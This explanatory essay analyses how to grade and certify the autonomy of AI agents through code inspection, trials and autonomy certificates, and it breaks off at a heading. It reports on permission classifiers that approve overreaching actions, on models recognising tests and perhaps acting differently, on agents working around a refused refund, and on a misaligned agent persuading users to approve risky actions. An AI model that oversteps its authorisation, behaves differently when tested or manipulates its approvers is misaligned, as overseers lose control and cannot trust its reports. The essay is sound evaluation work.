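Auto mode removes the person from most decisions. Claude Code still checks each action against standing rules, and allows harmless ones such as reading a file, as well as edits inside the project folder. A second model, the classifier, evaluates the rest. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decisions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user, or shuts down if it is running without a user interface.

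Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier let 17% of them through. It first runs a quick check that leans towards blocking, then a slower review of whatever that check flagged. The second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of overreaching actions let through from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

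By August the classifier was blocking 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its testers. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that this is better than asking people to click OK every few steps, but notes that 11% still got through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results. Other researchers reported much worse figures in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, where the automatic checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the user's authorisation.

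The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different kinds of action. Anthropic's testers saw plainly dangerous commands, but an action can exceed someone's authorisation and still look ordinary. Of the 143 such actions in the second study, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of the agent's tools. The classifier had no way to learn those rules, though a human approver who knew the organisation might have known them.

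Suppose the shop replaces the clerk with a model that checks every refund above 100 dollars. The gate stays in the same place in the code, perhaps under the same name, but no person now takes part in a large refund, so the agent moves from L4 to L5. The shop might still lose less money. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users may pick a mode to suit the task, so the difference is not all due to the classifier. Still, an automatic check can make an agent both safer and more autonomous, and an inspector who lowers the level because the check works well is grading risk instead of autonomy.

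### Grades that are too high

Code inspection overrates exercised autonomy when an agent doesn't use all the freedom it has. The refund agent is allowed to issue store credit of any size, but it may never have issued more than 20 dollars. In that case, L5 correctly describes what the shop permits but overstates what the agent does.

An agent may also wait for permission when nothing forces it to, as Claude Code does when it stops to ask. The agent in the inbox experiment could delete mail without permission, yet before compaction it waited in all 100 sessions. In 75 sessions the summary omitted the instruction, and in 47 of those the agent still deleted nothing. An inspector reading the agent's tools would have found no gate in any of these sessions and graded them all the same.

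Code inspection can also give too high a grade for permitted autonomy, the quantity the inspector set out to measure, when some limits are set outside the code. The shop's payment provider might refuse any refund larger than the original order, or the store-credit tool might lack a working password. Cihon and colleagues list outside dependencies among the things that code inspection can overlook, and Dai and colleagues warn that a repository may not show controls in hosted services or in a particular deployment.

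Human review often happens outside the agent's code too. Anthropic describes customers who run Claude Code in auto mode and have engineers review the finished pull requests. At Nuro, agents work on research overnight and have proposed changes ready by morning. An inspector who read only the agent's settings would find no human involvement, even though the changes await human review.

Code changes made with AI agents receive widely varying amounts of review. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests from the same open-source projects over the same period, counting comments and reviews from anyone except the author and AI bots. Of the requests submitted from an agent's own account, 1.3% closed without any such response, and projects merged 55.3%. An inspector who assumed that nobody checks these agents would greatly overrate their autonomy. When developers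 submitted work written together with an agent, 79.0% of the merged requests had no outside comment or review, compared with 19.8% of merged requests written by people alone. Assuming that a second person always looks at the code would lead an inspector to underrate the agent's autonomy in these cases.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers may use agents mostly for easy changes that need little discussion, but they did not test this. As with the requests that Amplifying examined, the lack of a recorded review doesn't prove that nobody read the code.

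Wu and colleagues also point out that a review of the finished code can miss harm, because a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code that the agent submits. Nuro's engineers decide in the morning whether to accept the agent's changes, but by then its commands have already run. The inspector therefore needs to assign a lower autonomy level to the code changes than to the commands.

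### When a code-based grade is an upper limit

Unused permissions, voluntary questions and outside review can only make an agent less autonomous than its grade. They do no harm to someone who wants an upper limit, meaning a level that the agent cannot exceed whatever the model does. For a code-based grade to be such a limit, four conditions have to hold:

1. The inspector has covered every route to the effect, including other tools, other modes and other agents that this one can influence. This is easier if the developer follows Dai and colleagues' advice to attach controls to the protected action or asset rather than to each interface.
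2. Software outside the model enforces each gate, and the agent cannot edit that software or its settings. Instructions in a prompt count for nothing.
3. The version, extensions and settings that the inspector read are the ones in use, and any change leads to a new grade. If users can loosen the settings, the grade must assume the loosest ones available to them.
4. A person answers each gate that the grade relies on. If the level is also supposed to mean that this person exercises judgement, someone has to test that separately, because the code cannot show it.

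An inspector who cannot find or interpret a setting should assume it has the most permissive value possible. Tests can support the second condition. Dai and colleagues recommend that each high-risk route have a test that fails if a developer removes the control.

The refund agent does not meet the first condition at L4 because store credit has no gate. The only upper limit an inspector can give for the whole agent is therefore L5. The shop could lower that limit for large payouts by putting refunds and credit behind a single check that adds up everything sent to a customer and holds any total above 100 dollars for the clerk. L4 would then be a true limit on those payouts, as long as the agent cannot alter the check and nobody replaces the clerk with a model. Smaller payouts would stay at L5.

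## When behavioural testing gives the wrong level

Trials can lead a tester to overrate or underrate the autonomy the refund agent exercises in the shop. Some errors come from what the tester scores, and others from differences between the trials and the shop.

### Capability mistaken for autonomy

In an assisted evaluation, an agent that keeps asking for help can get a low autonomy level, but so can one that fails without ever asking, even though it acted entirely alone.

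Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, show how often agents carry on without asking. They took 300 programming and database tasks that strong models could usually solve, and removed or muddled three to five necessary facts in each. For example, one task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent usually discovers a gap only after starting work. It can then question a simulated colleague, who supplies the fact if the question addresses the gap. The agent must fill every gap to pass the task.

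These are the results for the database tasks, where success means passing at least once in three attempts:

| Model | Success with all the facts | Success when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |

GPT-5.3-Codex consulted its colleague about the fewest gaps, so it exercised the most autonomy of the four models. An assisted evaluation could still give it the lowest rating. If the threshold is 0.3 and the user answers questions but volunteers nothing, Gemini and Claude pass with the user as a consultant, which makes them L3. Both GPT models fail, and reach the threshold only when the user does more of the work, which makes them L2 or L1. The test under-rates them because they didn't ask for help they needed.

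Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions. It asked about more of the gaps and succeeded more often. In an assisted evaluation, that model could move up a level because it had learned to consult people more.

The opposite error occurs when a better model raises the measured level but nobody has relaxed the oversight. The refund agent scores 0.78 without a clerk, which makes it L4 at a threshold of 0.79. If the shop switches to a model that correctly handles 99.5% rather than 97.5% of the complaints that don't need the clerk, the score rises to 0.80 × 0.995 = 0.796 and the agent is rated L5. The software still holds every refund above 100 dollars for the clerk, so the new level overstates the agent's autonomy.

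Such scores are still useful to someone deploying an agent, because they show how much help it needs. If the agent does much better with a clerk who explains the returns policy, the shop should employ a clerk who knows the policy, even if the agent never asks him anything.

The mistake is to assume that an agent will ask for the help it needs. Feng and colleagues suggest that a developer could use evidence of L3 in a safety argument, because an L3 agent will consult its user before acting. But GPT-5.3-Codex seldom consulted its user, even though it needed to. If its L3 grade came from success rates, the safety argument would fail. To support such an argument, a tester has to count the agent's requests for help as well as its successes. HiL-Bench covers only requests for facts, so it doesn't show whether the same models would ask for permission before making a payment.

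### The mix of tasks

The refund agent's score alone depends on how many complaints in the test call for a refund above 100 dollars. If *g* is that share, and the agent correctly handles 97.5% of the others, its score with no clerk present is

(1 − *g*) × 0.975.

| Share of large refunds | Score alone | Level at *T* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.780 | L4 |
| 10% | 0.878 | L4 |
| 5% | 0.926 | L5 |
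| 0% | 0.975 | L5 |

The level changes when the share falls below about 7.7%. The same software would therefore be rated L5 in a shop that sells mostly mugs and L4 in one that sells mostly coffee machines. L5 is too high wherever some refunds still have to wait for the clerk.

An unrepresentative test can also underrate the agent. If 20% of the test complaints call for large refunds but only 5% of the shop's do, the test suggests the agent can finish 78% of the work alone when the true figure is nearly 93%.

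The tester can avoid both errors by reporting each kind of complaint separately, in this case 97.5% for small refunds and zero for large ones. The shop can then weight the results by its own mix of complaints, and recalculate when that mix changes, for example in January, when customers return expensive presents.

Published benchmarks also have an unusual mix of tasks. Wang and colleagues matched the tasks in their 43 benchmarks to US occupations and found them heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. They estimate that 88% of management work is digital, yet management supplied only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. The benchmarks also seldom required an agent to deal with other people, so it had few reasons to consult anyone. Their results will therefore probably overstate an agent's autonomy in a job like handling complaints, where it often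 has to ask someone else what happened.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

The shop's agent can issue store credit of any size without approval. Suppose a tester gives it 300 test complaints and never sees it issue a customer more than 100 dollars without the clerk's approval. 300 trials are too few to show that the agent never does this.

If the agent makes an ungated large payment with probability *p* on each complaint, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

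(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. With 300 trials the limit is about 1%, so in a shop that receives 10,000 complaints a year, the tester's clean record is compatible with about 100 large payments that no person approved. To reduce the limit to one complaint in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 trials without such a payment.

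The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. But a payment once in 1,000 complaints would still be serious for the shop, and a test of 300 complaints would miss it about 74% of the time (0.999^300 ≈ 0.74).

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that each is as likely to produce the payment as a real complaint in the shop. If the tester made up the 300 trials by running 30 complaints ten times each, and the payment depends mainly on what the customer writes, the test has closer to 30 independent trials and the limit is nearer 10%. The rule gives no limit on behaviour whose trigger is missing from the test. For example, if the agent makes large payments only after compaction has removed an instruction, short trials will not reveal this behaviour, however many the tester runs.

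A small test can miss a rare payment by the agent and rate its autonomy too low. It can also miss a rare request for help and rate the agent's autonomy too high, though an unexpected question to the clerk causes the shop little trouble.

A tester can learn more from 300 trials by choosing complaints likely to prompt the payment, such as one from a customer who refuses to wait for a refund and demands 500 dollars of credit at once. If the agent still never pays, that is better evidence about the worst case. The tester can't use those trials to estimate how often the agent makes the payment in ordinary business, because the complaints aren't typical.

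### Who answers during the test

The harness is the software that runs the trials, including any stand-in for the user. A harness with no user, as in the first round of an assisted evaluation, can under-rate an agent that waits for an answer and over-rate one that guesses because nobody is there to ask.

A harness that automatically approves every request raises the refund agent's score to 0.975, just as a clerk's approval would. A tester who believes that nobody took part will then grade the agent L5 at a threshold of 0.9, when it should be L4. To prevent this, the log has to record each automatic approval as a request that a person would have had to answer.

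A test in which the clerk approves everything also hides what the agent does after a refusal. If the clerk turned down a 150-dollar refund, the agent might drop the matter or issue 150 dollars of store credit instead. The test could therefore under-rate an agent that works around the clerk.

Testers often use a language model to play the user, because people are slow and expensive. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 models played the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same agent serving them. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the best of them.

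The simulated customers were too easy to serve. They gave more of the necessary details at once than people did and were less likely to make accusations when unhappy. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. With a threshold of 0.7, an agent could pass with simulated customers and fail with real ones, in which case a tester who used only simulated customers would over-rate it by at least a level.

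Zhou and colleagues also found that people often disagreed with the automatic check of whether a task had succeeded. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had passed. Changing who judges success could therefore move an agent across the threshold even if every conversation stayed the same.

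The choice of simulator also affects test results. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on a set of retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They then gave a sample of these tasks to people in the United States. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of runs with a simulated customer, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. But on tasks where it had failed every run with the simulator, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Part of that improvement may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. They classed a task as hardest if the agent had failed it five times out of five, and some of those failures were probably bad luck. Even so, a tester can't correct for simulated customers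 by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

The success rate also varied between groups of real customers. It was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. If the threshold for a level fell between those figures, the agent would need more help to serve the second group, and a single grade would not show this.

Both teams studied simulated customers. In an assisted evaluation of the refund agent, the model would play the clerk instead. A simulated clerk who volunteers too much would probably inflate the grade in the same way, but neither team tested this.

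### Different requests and missing systems

Benchmark instructions are usually more complete than the requests people make. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) used a model to rewrite 74 web tasks in the words of different simulated users, such as retired people and professionals with a deadline. Across nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, average task completion fell from 0.689 with the original wording to 0.441 with the rewritten wording. In most of the runs that lost points, the agent tried to do what the user had asked but got it wrong.

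In 11.2% of those runs, however, the user had asked the agent to stop before a certain step, and the checker counted the stop as a failure. One simulated user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent an offer to a freelancer. The agent stopped before sending it, and the checker marked the task as failed, but the user rated the agent five out of five.

A tester with the same checker would conclude that the agent couldn't finish and would give it more help in the next round. This would under-rate the agent, which was only following its instructions. A tester who used only the original wording would over-rate how much the agent completes alone for cautious users.

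Trials usually take place in a sandbox so that mistakes don't affect live systems. The shop's test payment service might accept every refund immediately, whereas the real one sometimes times out. After a timeout, the agent can either try again, which might pay the refund twice, or ask the clerk. If it would ask the clerk, a test without timeouts overstates its autonomy level.

A sandbox may also lack something the agent relies on. Without a live connection to the courier, the agent might ask the clerk about parcels it would normally trace itself, and its measured autonomy level would then be too low.

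Lassiter and Bent describe a measure that can reveal part of this problem. The tester runs the tasks normally, then again with faults such as timeouts, and divides the success rate with faults by the normal one. If the refund agent completes 90% of tasks normally and 72% with faults, the ratio is 0.8. A tester measuring autonomy should also compare the number of requests to the clerk, because an agent might keep its success rate up by asking for more help.

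### When the model recognises the test

A model may recognise even a realistic sandbox as a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models several hundred records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Models released since then may do better still.

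*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activity of six open-weight models. The classifier scored above 0.7 on the same scale for all six.

Neither result shows that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The models in EvalDetectBench were answering a direct question, which they might never consider while working on a refund. A classifier may pick up information that the model doesn't use. But the EvalDetectBench paper cites earlier experiments in which researchers altered these internal signals and the models' safety-related behaviour changed, so testers have reason to worry that recognising a test affects behaviour.

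A behavioural test could grade an agent too low or too high. If the refund agent recognises a test and becomes careful, it may ask the clerk about payments it would make in the shop without asking, and the tester will under-rate its autonomy. If it decides the money isn't real, it may pay without asking when it would normally check, and the tester will over-rate its autonomy. A transcript in which the agent asks permission looks the same whether or not the agent would have asked a real clerk.

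Comparing the trials with the shop's logs would help detect this error. Suppose the agent consults the clerk on 30% of test complaints but only 10% of similar complaints from real customers, under the same settings. The trials then gave too low an autonomy level, although the comparison can't show whether the agent recognised the test or reacted to something else in the sandbox.

The tester can also make the test harder to recognise by using past complaints, with their typing errors and missing order numbers, instead of tidy invented ones. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend publishing a test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is. A low figure would be reassuring only if the model had answered honestly, and they did not test whether it had.

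### From one agent to a team

An autonomy level assigned to one agent may no longer apply when several agents share the work. In November 2026, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders. Every agent in a comparison ran on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked that it catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

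The teams usually gave up more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with the other two models. But when the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. Neither how a model performed alone nor how it performed in a team on another task would have predicted these gaps.

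Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data and to notice that it would harm patients. When an agent noticed, the team was less likely to try to fix the program. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was much weaker for the recommender.

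Requiring coders to report safety concerns to the project manager did not reliably help. The most effective change was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

The study measured safety outcomes, not autonomy levels, and covered only Claude models. It still matters for grading because an agent must notice a problem before it can ask a person about it. Suppose the shop divides the refund agent's work among three agents, one to read complaints, one to check evidence and one to make payments. The original agent asked the clerk about unclear photographs. In the team, the paying agent may assume that the checking agent has dealt with an unclear photograph, and pay the customer without asking the clerk. Trials of the original agent would then under-rate the team's autonomy.

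Grading each member of the team separately could make the error worse. Feng and colleagues count another AI agent as a user, so a coder that often consults its AI project manager could be graded L3 even if no person takes part in the work. Nine such grades would badly under-rate a team that is operating at L5 from a person's point of view. The tester needs to run the whole team and count only the requests that reach a person.

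## Autonomy certificates and what each kind of evidence can prove

A small shop that buys an agent is unlikely to read its code or run hundreds of trials. An autonomy certificate would let a third party do that work once on behalf of all buyers. Feng and colleagues propose that the certificate be a digital document that sets the highest autonomy level at which an agent can operate, given its technical specification (such as its model, prompts and tools) and its environment. The developer would keep the certificate in the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it.

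### From autonomy case to certificate

The developer first writes an autonomy case, which gives evidence and arguments that the agent acts at a stated level and no higher. Feng and colleagues model it on the safety case, in which engineers argue that a system is safe in a particular setting. Both kinds of case contain objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope.

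Suppose the shop has put refunds and store credit behind a single check, and the refund agent's developer wants an L4 certificate for payouts above 100 dollars. The objective is that the clerk accepts every such payout before it is made. The argument is that all money and credit pass through the check. The evidence is the code and a set of test logs, and the scope is this version of the agent in this shop. The certificate would have to cover only payouts above 100 dollars, since smaller ones stay at L5.

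The procedure then has four steps:

1. The developer gives the third party the autonomy case and a working copy of the agent, deployed privately for testing. The third party could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company.
2. The third party runs private evaluations to find out whether the agent meets the objectives in the case.
3. If it does, the third party issues a certificate for that level. If not, it tells the developer and asks for a new version of the agent, the case or both.
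4. When the specification or the environment changes, the developer goes through the procedure again. A minor change may need only a quick review.

Feng and colleagues give the example of a new tool that can alter a database, creating new situations where the agent may need approval. Such changes are easy to miss. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent with approval to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments without anyone deploying new code. The paper recommends fresh approval whenever someone adds a tool or changes its description. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for agents in energy systems, adds changes to the agent's memory as a reason for fresh approval. *ARC* (2026), which concerns robots that learn on site, notes that a system may have changed substantially 90 days after its assessment, and proposes an authorisation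 that lapses when current performance data no longer support it.

None of these triggers would cover a change of clerk. If a careful clerk leaves and the shop hires one who accepts everything, the model, prompts, tools and software stay the same, so the developer has no obvious reason to renew the certificate.

Feng and colleagues expect certificates to help evaluators concentrate on the parts of an agent that matter most at its level, such as long-term planning at L4 and L5, or deciding when to ask for feedback at L2 and L3. They also expect that developers who combine agents from different companies could use certificates to predict which ones will work together. For example, a team of only L1 agents would wait for instructions, while L5 agents might communicate so little that their developers would struggle to steer or audit them.

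Code inspection is only a preliminary check in this scheme, because Feng and colleagues rely on evaluations to show how the agent and its user interact. That is reasonable for some claims in an autonomy case, but code is often stronger evidence for a claim about an agent's maximum autonomy level.

### A claim about every run

An L4 certificate for large payouts makes a claim of this form:

for every run *r* and every payout *a* above 100 dollars in *r*, a person accepted *a* before it took effect.

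A single log entry showing that $150 of store credit was issued without the clerk's involvement can refute the claim. Clean trials cannot prove it, however many are run, because the next customer may write something that no tester tried. By the rule of three, 300 clean trials still allow a failure rate of about 1%.

An inspector can reason about all runs at once. If the check is the only code that can send money or credit, and it sends nothing large until the clerk accepts, then no large payout can go out before the clerk accepts it, whatever the model outputs. The inspector only has to confirm that the conditions for a valid upper limit hold, such as the check covering every payout route, and doesn't have to predict the model's behaviour.

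Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, reach the same conclusion about platforms on which a bank's staff build their own agents. At BNY, 20,000 employees are building agents, and nobody could thoroughly test every agent. Hsu and colleagues want the platform's owner to state a maximum autonomy level for every session on it. A single session above that level would disprove the statement, so they base assurance on how the platform's control software is designed and built, and use adversarial testing to look for such a session.

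Trials are therefore still useful when the argument comes from code, because the inspector may have overlooked a route. A tester who persuades the agent to send 150 dollars of loyalty points would expose the mistake.

How much a code inspection can prove also depends on the level. Software can enforce an L1 limit by holding every action until the user accepts it. It can enforce an L4 limit by holding every consequential action in the same way, provided the developer has listed those actions. An L3 limit is harder to enforce, because the software can open a text box but cannot make the model produce a useful question there. A developer who wants an L3 certificate therefore has to rely partly on trials, which can only estimate how often the agent consults its user.

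Code also cannot show that the person at an approval gate decides anything. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes limits on autonomy in software security, holds that someone who cannot meet its conditions for approving actions should not count as oversight. A certifier would have to test the clerk separately, for instance with planted refund requests.

The evidence for an autonomy case therefore has to vary with the claim:

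| Claim about the refund agent | What code inspection can do | What trials and logs can do |
|---|---|---|
| No large payout leaves without acceptance | Establish it, if software enforces the gate on every route | Refute it with one case; otherwise only limit the likely failure rate |
| A person, not a model, answers the gate | Show where the request goes | Show who answered, if the log identifies them |
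| The clerk judges each request | Nothing | Estimate how many planted bad requests he catches |
| The agent asks for advice when it is unsure | Show that it has a way to ask | Estimate how often it asks, on the cases tested |
| The clerk can stop a job partway through | Show what the stop control interrupts | Show whether it worked when someone used it |
| The agent handles 90% of complaints correctly | Very little | Estimate the rate for a given mix of complaints |

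*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggested certifying agents a few months before Feng and colleagues did. It proposes limiting certificates to what can feasibly be known about an agent, such as the level of autonomy at which it is authorised to act. That is a claim about permitted autonomy, so an inspector can often settle it. The paper questions whether anyone can put useful bounds on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint, and warns that a certificate without a meaningful guarantee could create a false sense of security.

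### A limit or a licence

"The maximum level at which an agent can operate" could mean that an agent with an L4 certificate never acts with more independence than L4, or that it is fit to work at L4. Feng and colleagues define the autonomy case as proof of a limit, but they also describe the certificate as prescribing a maximum and stating what the agent is permitted to do, so a buyer could easily take it as proof that the agent is fit to work at that level.

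Showing that an agent stays within its autonomy level takes different evidence from showing that it does its job well. A refund agent that always waits for the clerk before any large payout stays within an L4 limit even if it pays the wrong customer half the time, but it makes too many mistakes to be licensed to prepare refunds for a busy clerk.

Some later proposals are closer to licences. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) adapts the five user roles to agents that analyse satellite images after disasters, and requires evidence of reliability for each level. To reach L3, an agent must succeed repeatedly on replayed past events and abstain when the images cannot support an answer. Repetition makes the test much harder, because an agent that succeeds on 90% of independent attempts succeeds four times in a row only 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). According to the paper, no agent has formally passed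 even the first stage, because no benchmark reports both repeated success and abstention. It concludes that current evidence supports only L1 and L2 in this field.

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a "Trust Certificate" with three verdicts: approved, conditional and rejected. They take the agent's autonomy level from its configuration and test its behaviour in simulation, with more scenarios and a higher pass mark at higher levels. They acknowledge that simulation provides statistical evidence, not formal guarantees. In their pilot, scenarios generated from structured descriptions of each industry's rules covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built around invented user types, so even the better set left about half of the requirements untested.

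### Designed autonomy and needed help

Feng and colleagues define autonomy by an agent's design, but assisted evaluation grades the agent by the least help it needs to succeed. That amount of help can change with the model even if the design stays the same.

This can make a certificate false. Suppose the refund agent's check has a fault, and in the first round, with no clerk present, the agent sends ten large refunds to the wrong customers. The tester counts these as ten failures, which puts the agent below the threshold, and the evaluation moves on to a round with an approver. If the agent passes that round, it is rated L4. The tester has then treated the ten refunds as evidence that the agent needs a clerk. But they show that it will act without one, so each is a counterexample to the claim that it never exceeds L4.

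Raising the threshold also makes it easier to get a certificate with a low maximum autonomy level, because the agent needs more help to pass. Some developers would welcome a lower level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), for example, adopts the five levels and calls for more rigorous controls at the higher ones. A company that wanted to avoid those controls could submit a weaker agent or argue for a stricter threshold.

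Feng and colleagues partly answer this. They accept that capability and environment influence autonomy, and argue only that developers can make a separate choice about it. They also base the final level on the log of what the user did, not on the success rate alone. On this view, the threshold is there to find a round in which the work gets done, so that the log records a normal working relationship. Safin and Balta similarly read the levels as a design for how a person and an agent share control, review and responsibility.

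This answer works when the agent fails without help because of its design. The refund agent cannot finish large refunds without the clerk because the software holds them, so its poor score in the first round reflects the shop's choice. The answer doesn't work when the agent drops to L3 because a weaker model needs the clerk to explain the returns policy, since nobody designed it to consult him.

A certifier could still tell the two cases apart if the log recorded who started each exchange. Feng and colleagues write that an evaluation should measure the involvement an agent *requests*, which is better to measure than the involvement it needs. The certifier could count the agent's requests and the stops that software forced, and leave out help that the clerk volunteered. To check a maximum, the certifier should also keep the logs of failed rounds and look for the most independent thing the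 agent did in any of them.

### One click from full autonomy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set some of their risk thresholds by whether a system can complete certain tasks autonomously, such as doing AI research or earning its own revenue. Feng and colleagues objected that an L4 agent that needs one click of approval to earn revenue is about as risky as an L5 agent that needs none.

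Feng and colleagues use the example to argue for certificates, which would help researchers find such cases. The example is also a reason not to measure risk by the level on a certificate, since the two agents would hold different certificates.

How much the click reduces the risk depends on who makes it. If an agent attempts *h* harmful actions and the approver refuses a share *c* of them, then

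harmful actions that go ahead = (1 − *c*) × *h*.

At L5 nobody is there to refuse, so *c* is zero and all harmful attempts go ahead. At L4, with approvers like Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, about 86 of every 100 harmful attempts would go ahead. An attentive clerk who caught 95% would let five through. A user who wants the harmful result, such as someone running a fraud, would approve all 100, the same as at L5.

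The approver's share may not stay constant either. Feng and colleagues ask how to stop a misaligned agent, one whose objective conflicts with its user's, from gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve risky actions. The agent would then lower *c* itself, while the log would still record only acceptances.

The autonomy level also doesn't measure how much harm each action can do. Hsu and colleagues note that a fully autonomous agent that can only read is less risky, judged by its actions alone, than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. The read-only agent would still have the higher autonomy level. They add that access to sensitive data can raise the read-only agent's risk considerably, so it could turn out to be the riskier of the two.

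Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) make a related criticism in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They find the five user roles clear and widely applicable, but object that the framework offers no explicit way to assess an agent's capabilities or to reason about the consequences of giving it a particular level. Their alternative grades capability from C1 to C5 and permission from A1 to A5. Reviewers assess capability first, which sets the highest permission they will consider. They then weigh the possible impact, whether the actions are reversible and who is accountable, and lower the permission until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still unacceptable at A1, the developers have to redesign the application.

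The criticism is fair about consequences. A certificate can show that the shop's agent is limited to L4 for large payouts, but not whether L4 is low enough. But Zheng and colleagues' own cap is a rule for what reviewers should allow, and it does not limit what the software permits. A shop can give a weak model an ungated payment tool, and the model's mistakes will then reach customers directly.

A certificate is therefore more useful for deciding which parts of an agent to examine, the first purpose Feng and colleagues describe. Before treating an L4 agent as safer than an L5 agent, the shop would need to know what each can do, how much of it can be undone, and how often the approver refuses actions he should refuse.

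### No certificates yet

No organisation appears to have issued an autonomy certificate by early December 2026. Hsu and colleagues wrote in September that no published standard specifies how to state, in a form others can test, what a deployed agent may do, how autonomously it may do it and with what containment. The AI Agent Index grades products from L1 to L5, but its grades don't bind developers to anything.

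The closest existing schemes certify something broader than an agent's autonomy level. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company have launched a certification based on an independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The telecoms industry association TM Forum is developing a "Trustworthy AI Governance Certification" with Accenture, according to Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture*. It will assess companies' governance and trust procedures, which could be excellent even at a company running an agent at L5.

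A government autonomy certificate might look more like a register. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Agents* (2025) recommends that Congress create an "Autonomy Passport". Before releasing agents with advanced capabilities, such as handling money or running code, companies would have to record what the agent can do, where it can operate, how they tested it and whom to contact in an emergency. The summary of the proposal doesn't mention an autonomy level, but the record would list what the agent can do, which a level leaves out.

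Any issuer would also have to earn trust. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did none of the checks it claimed to do. One study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without, perhaps because sites that visitors were wary of had the most to gain from a seal. Developers of risky agents could have the same incentive to seek certification. Feng and colleagues would let companies issue certificates for profit but do not explain who would check the issuers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests overseeing certifiers and requiring them to disclose how they work.

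## Schemes that check the configuration against observed behaviour

If the shop's clerk starts accepting every refund without reading it, a grade based only on the refund agent's code stays the same, because the code hasn't changed. In September 2026 Hsu and colleagues circulated a working draft of the Agent Reliability Profile, a scheme designed for banks and other financial firms. Under this scheme the grade would change, because a Profile starts from what the settings permit, then uses tests and logs to check whether the controls work in practice.

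### What a Profile claims

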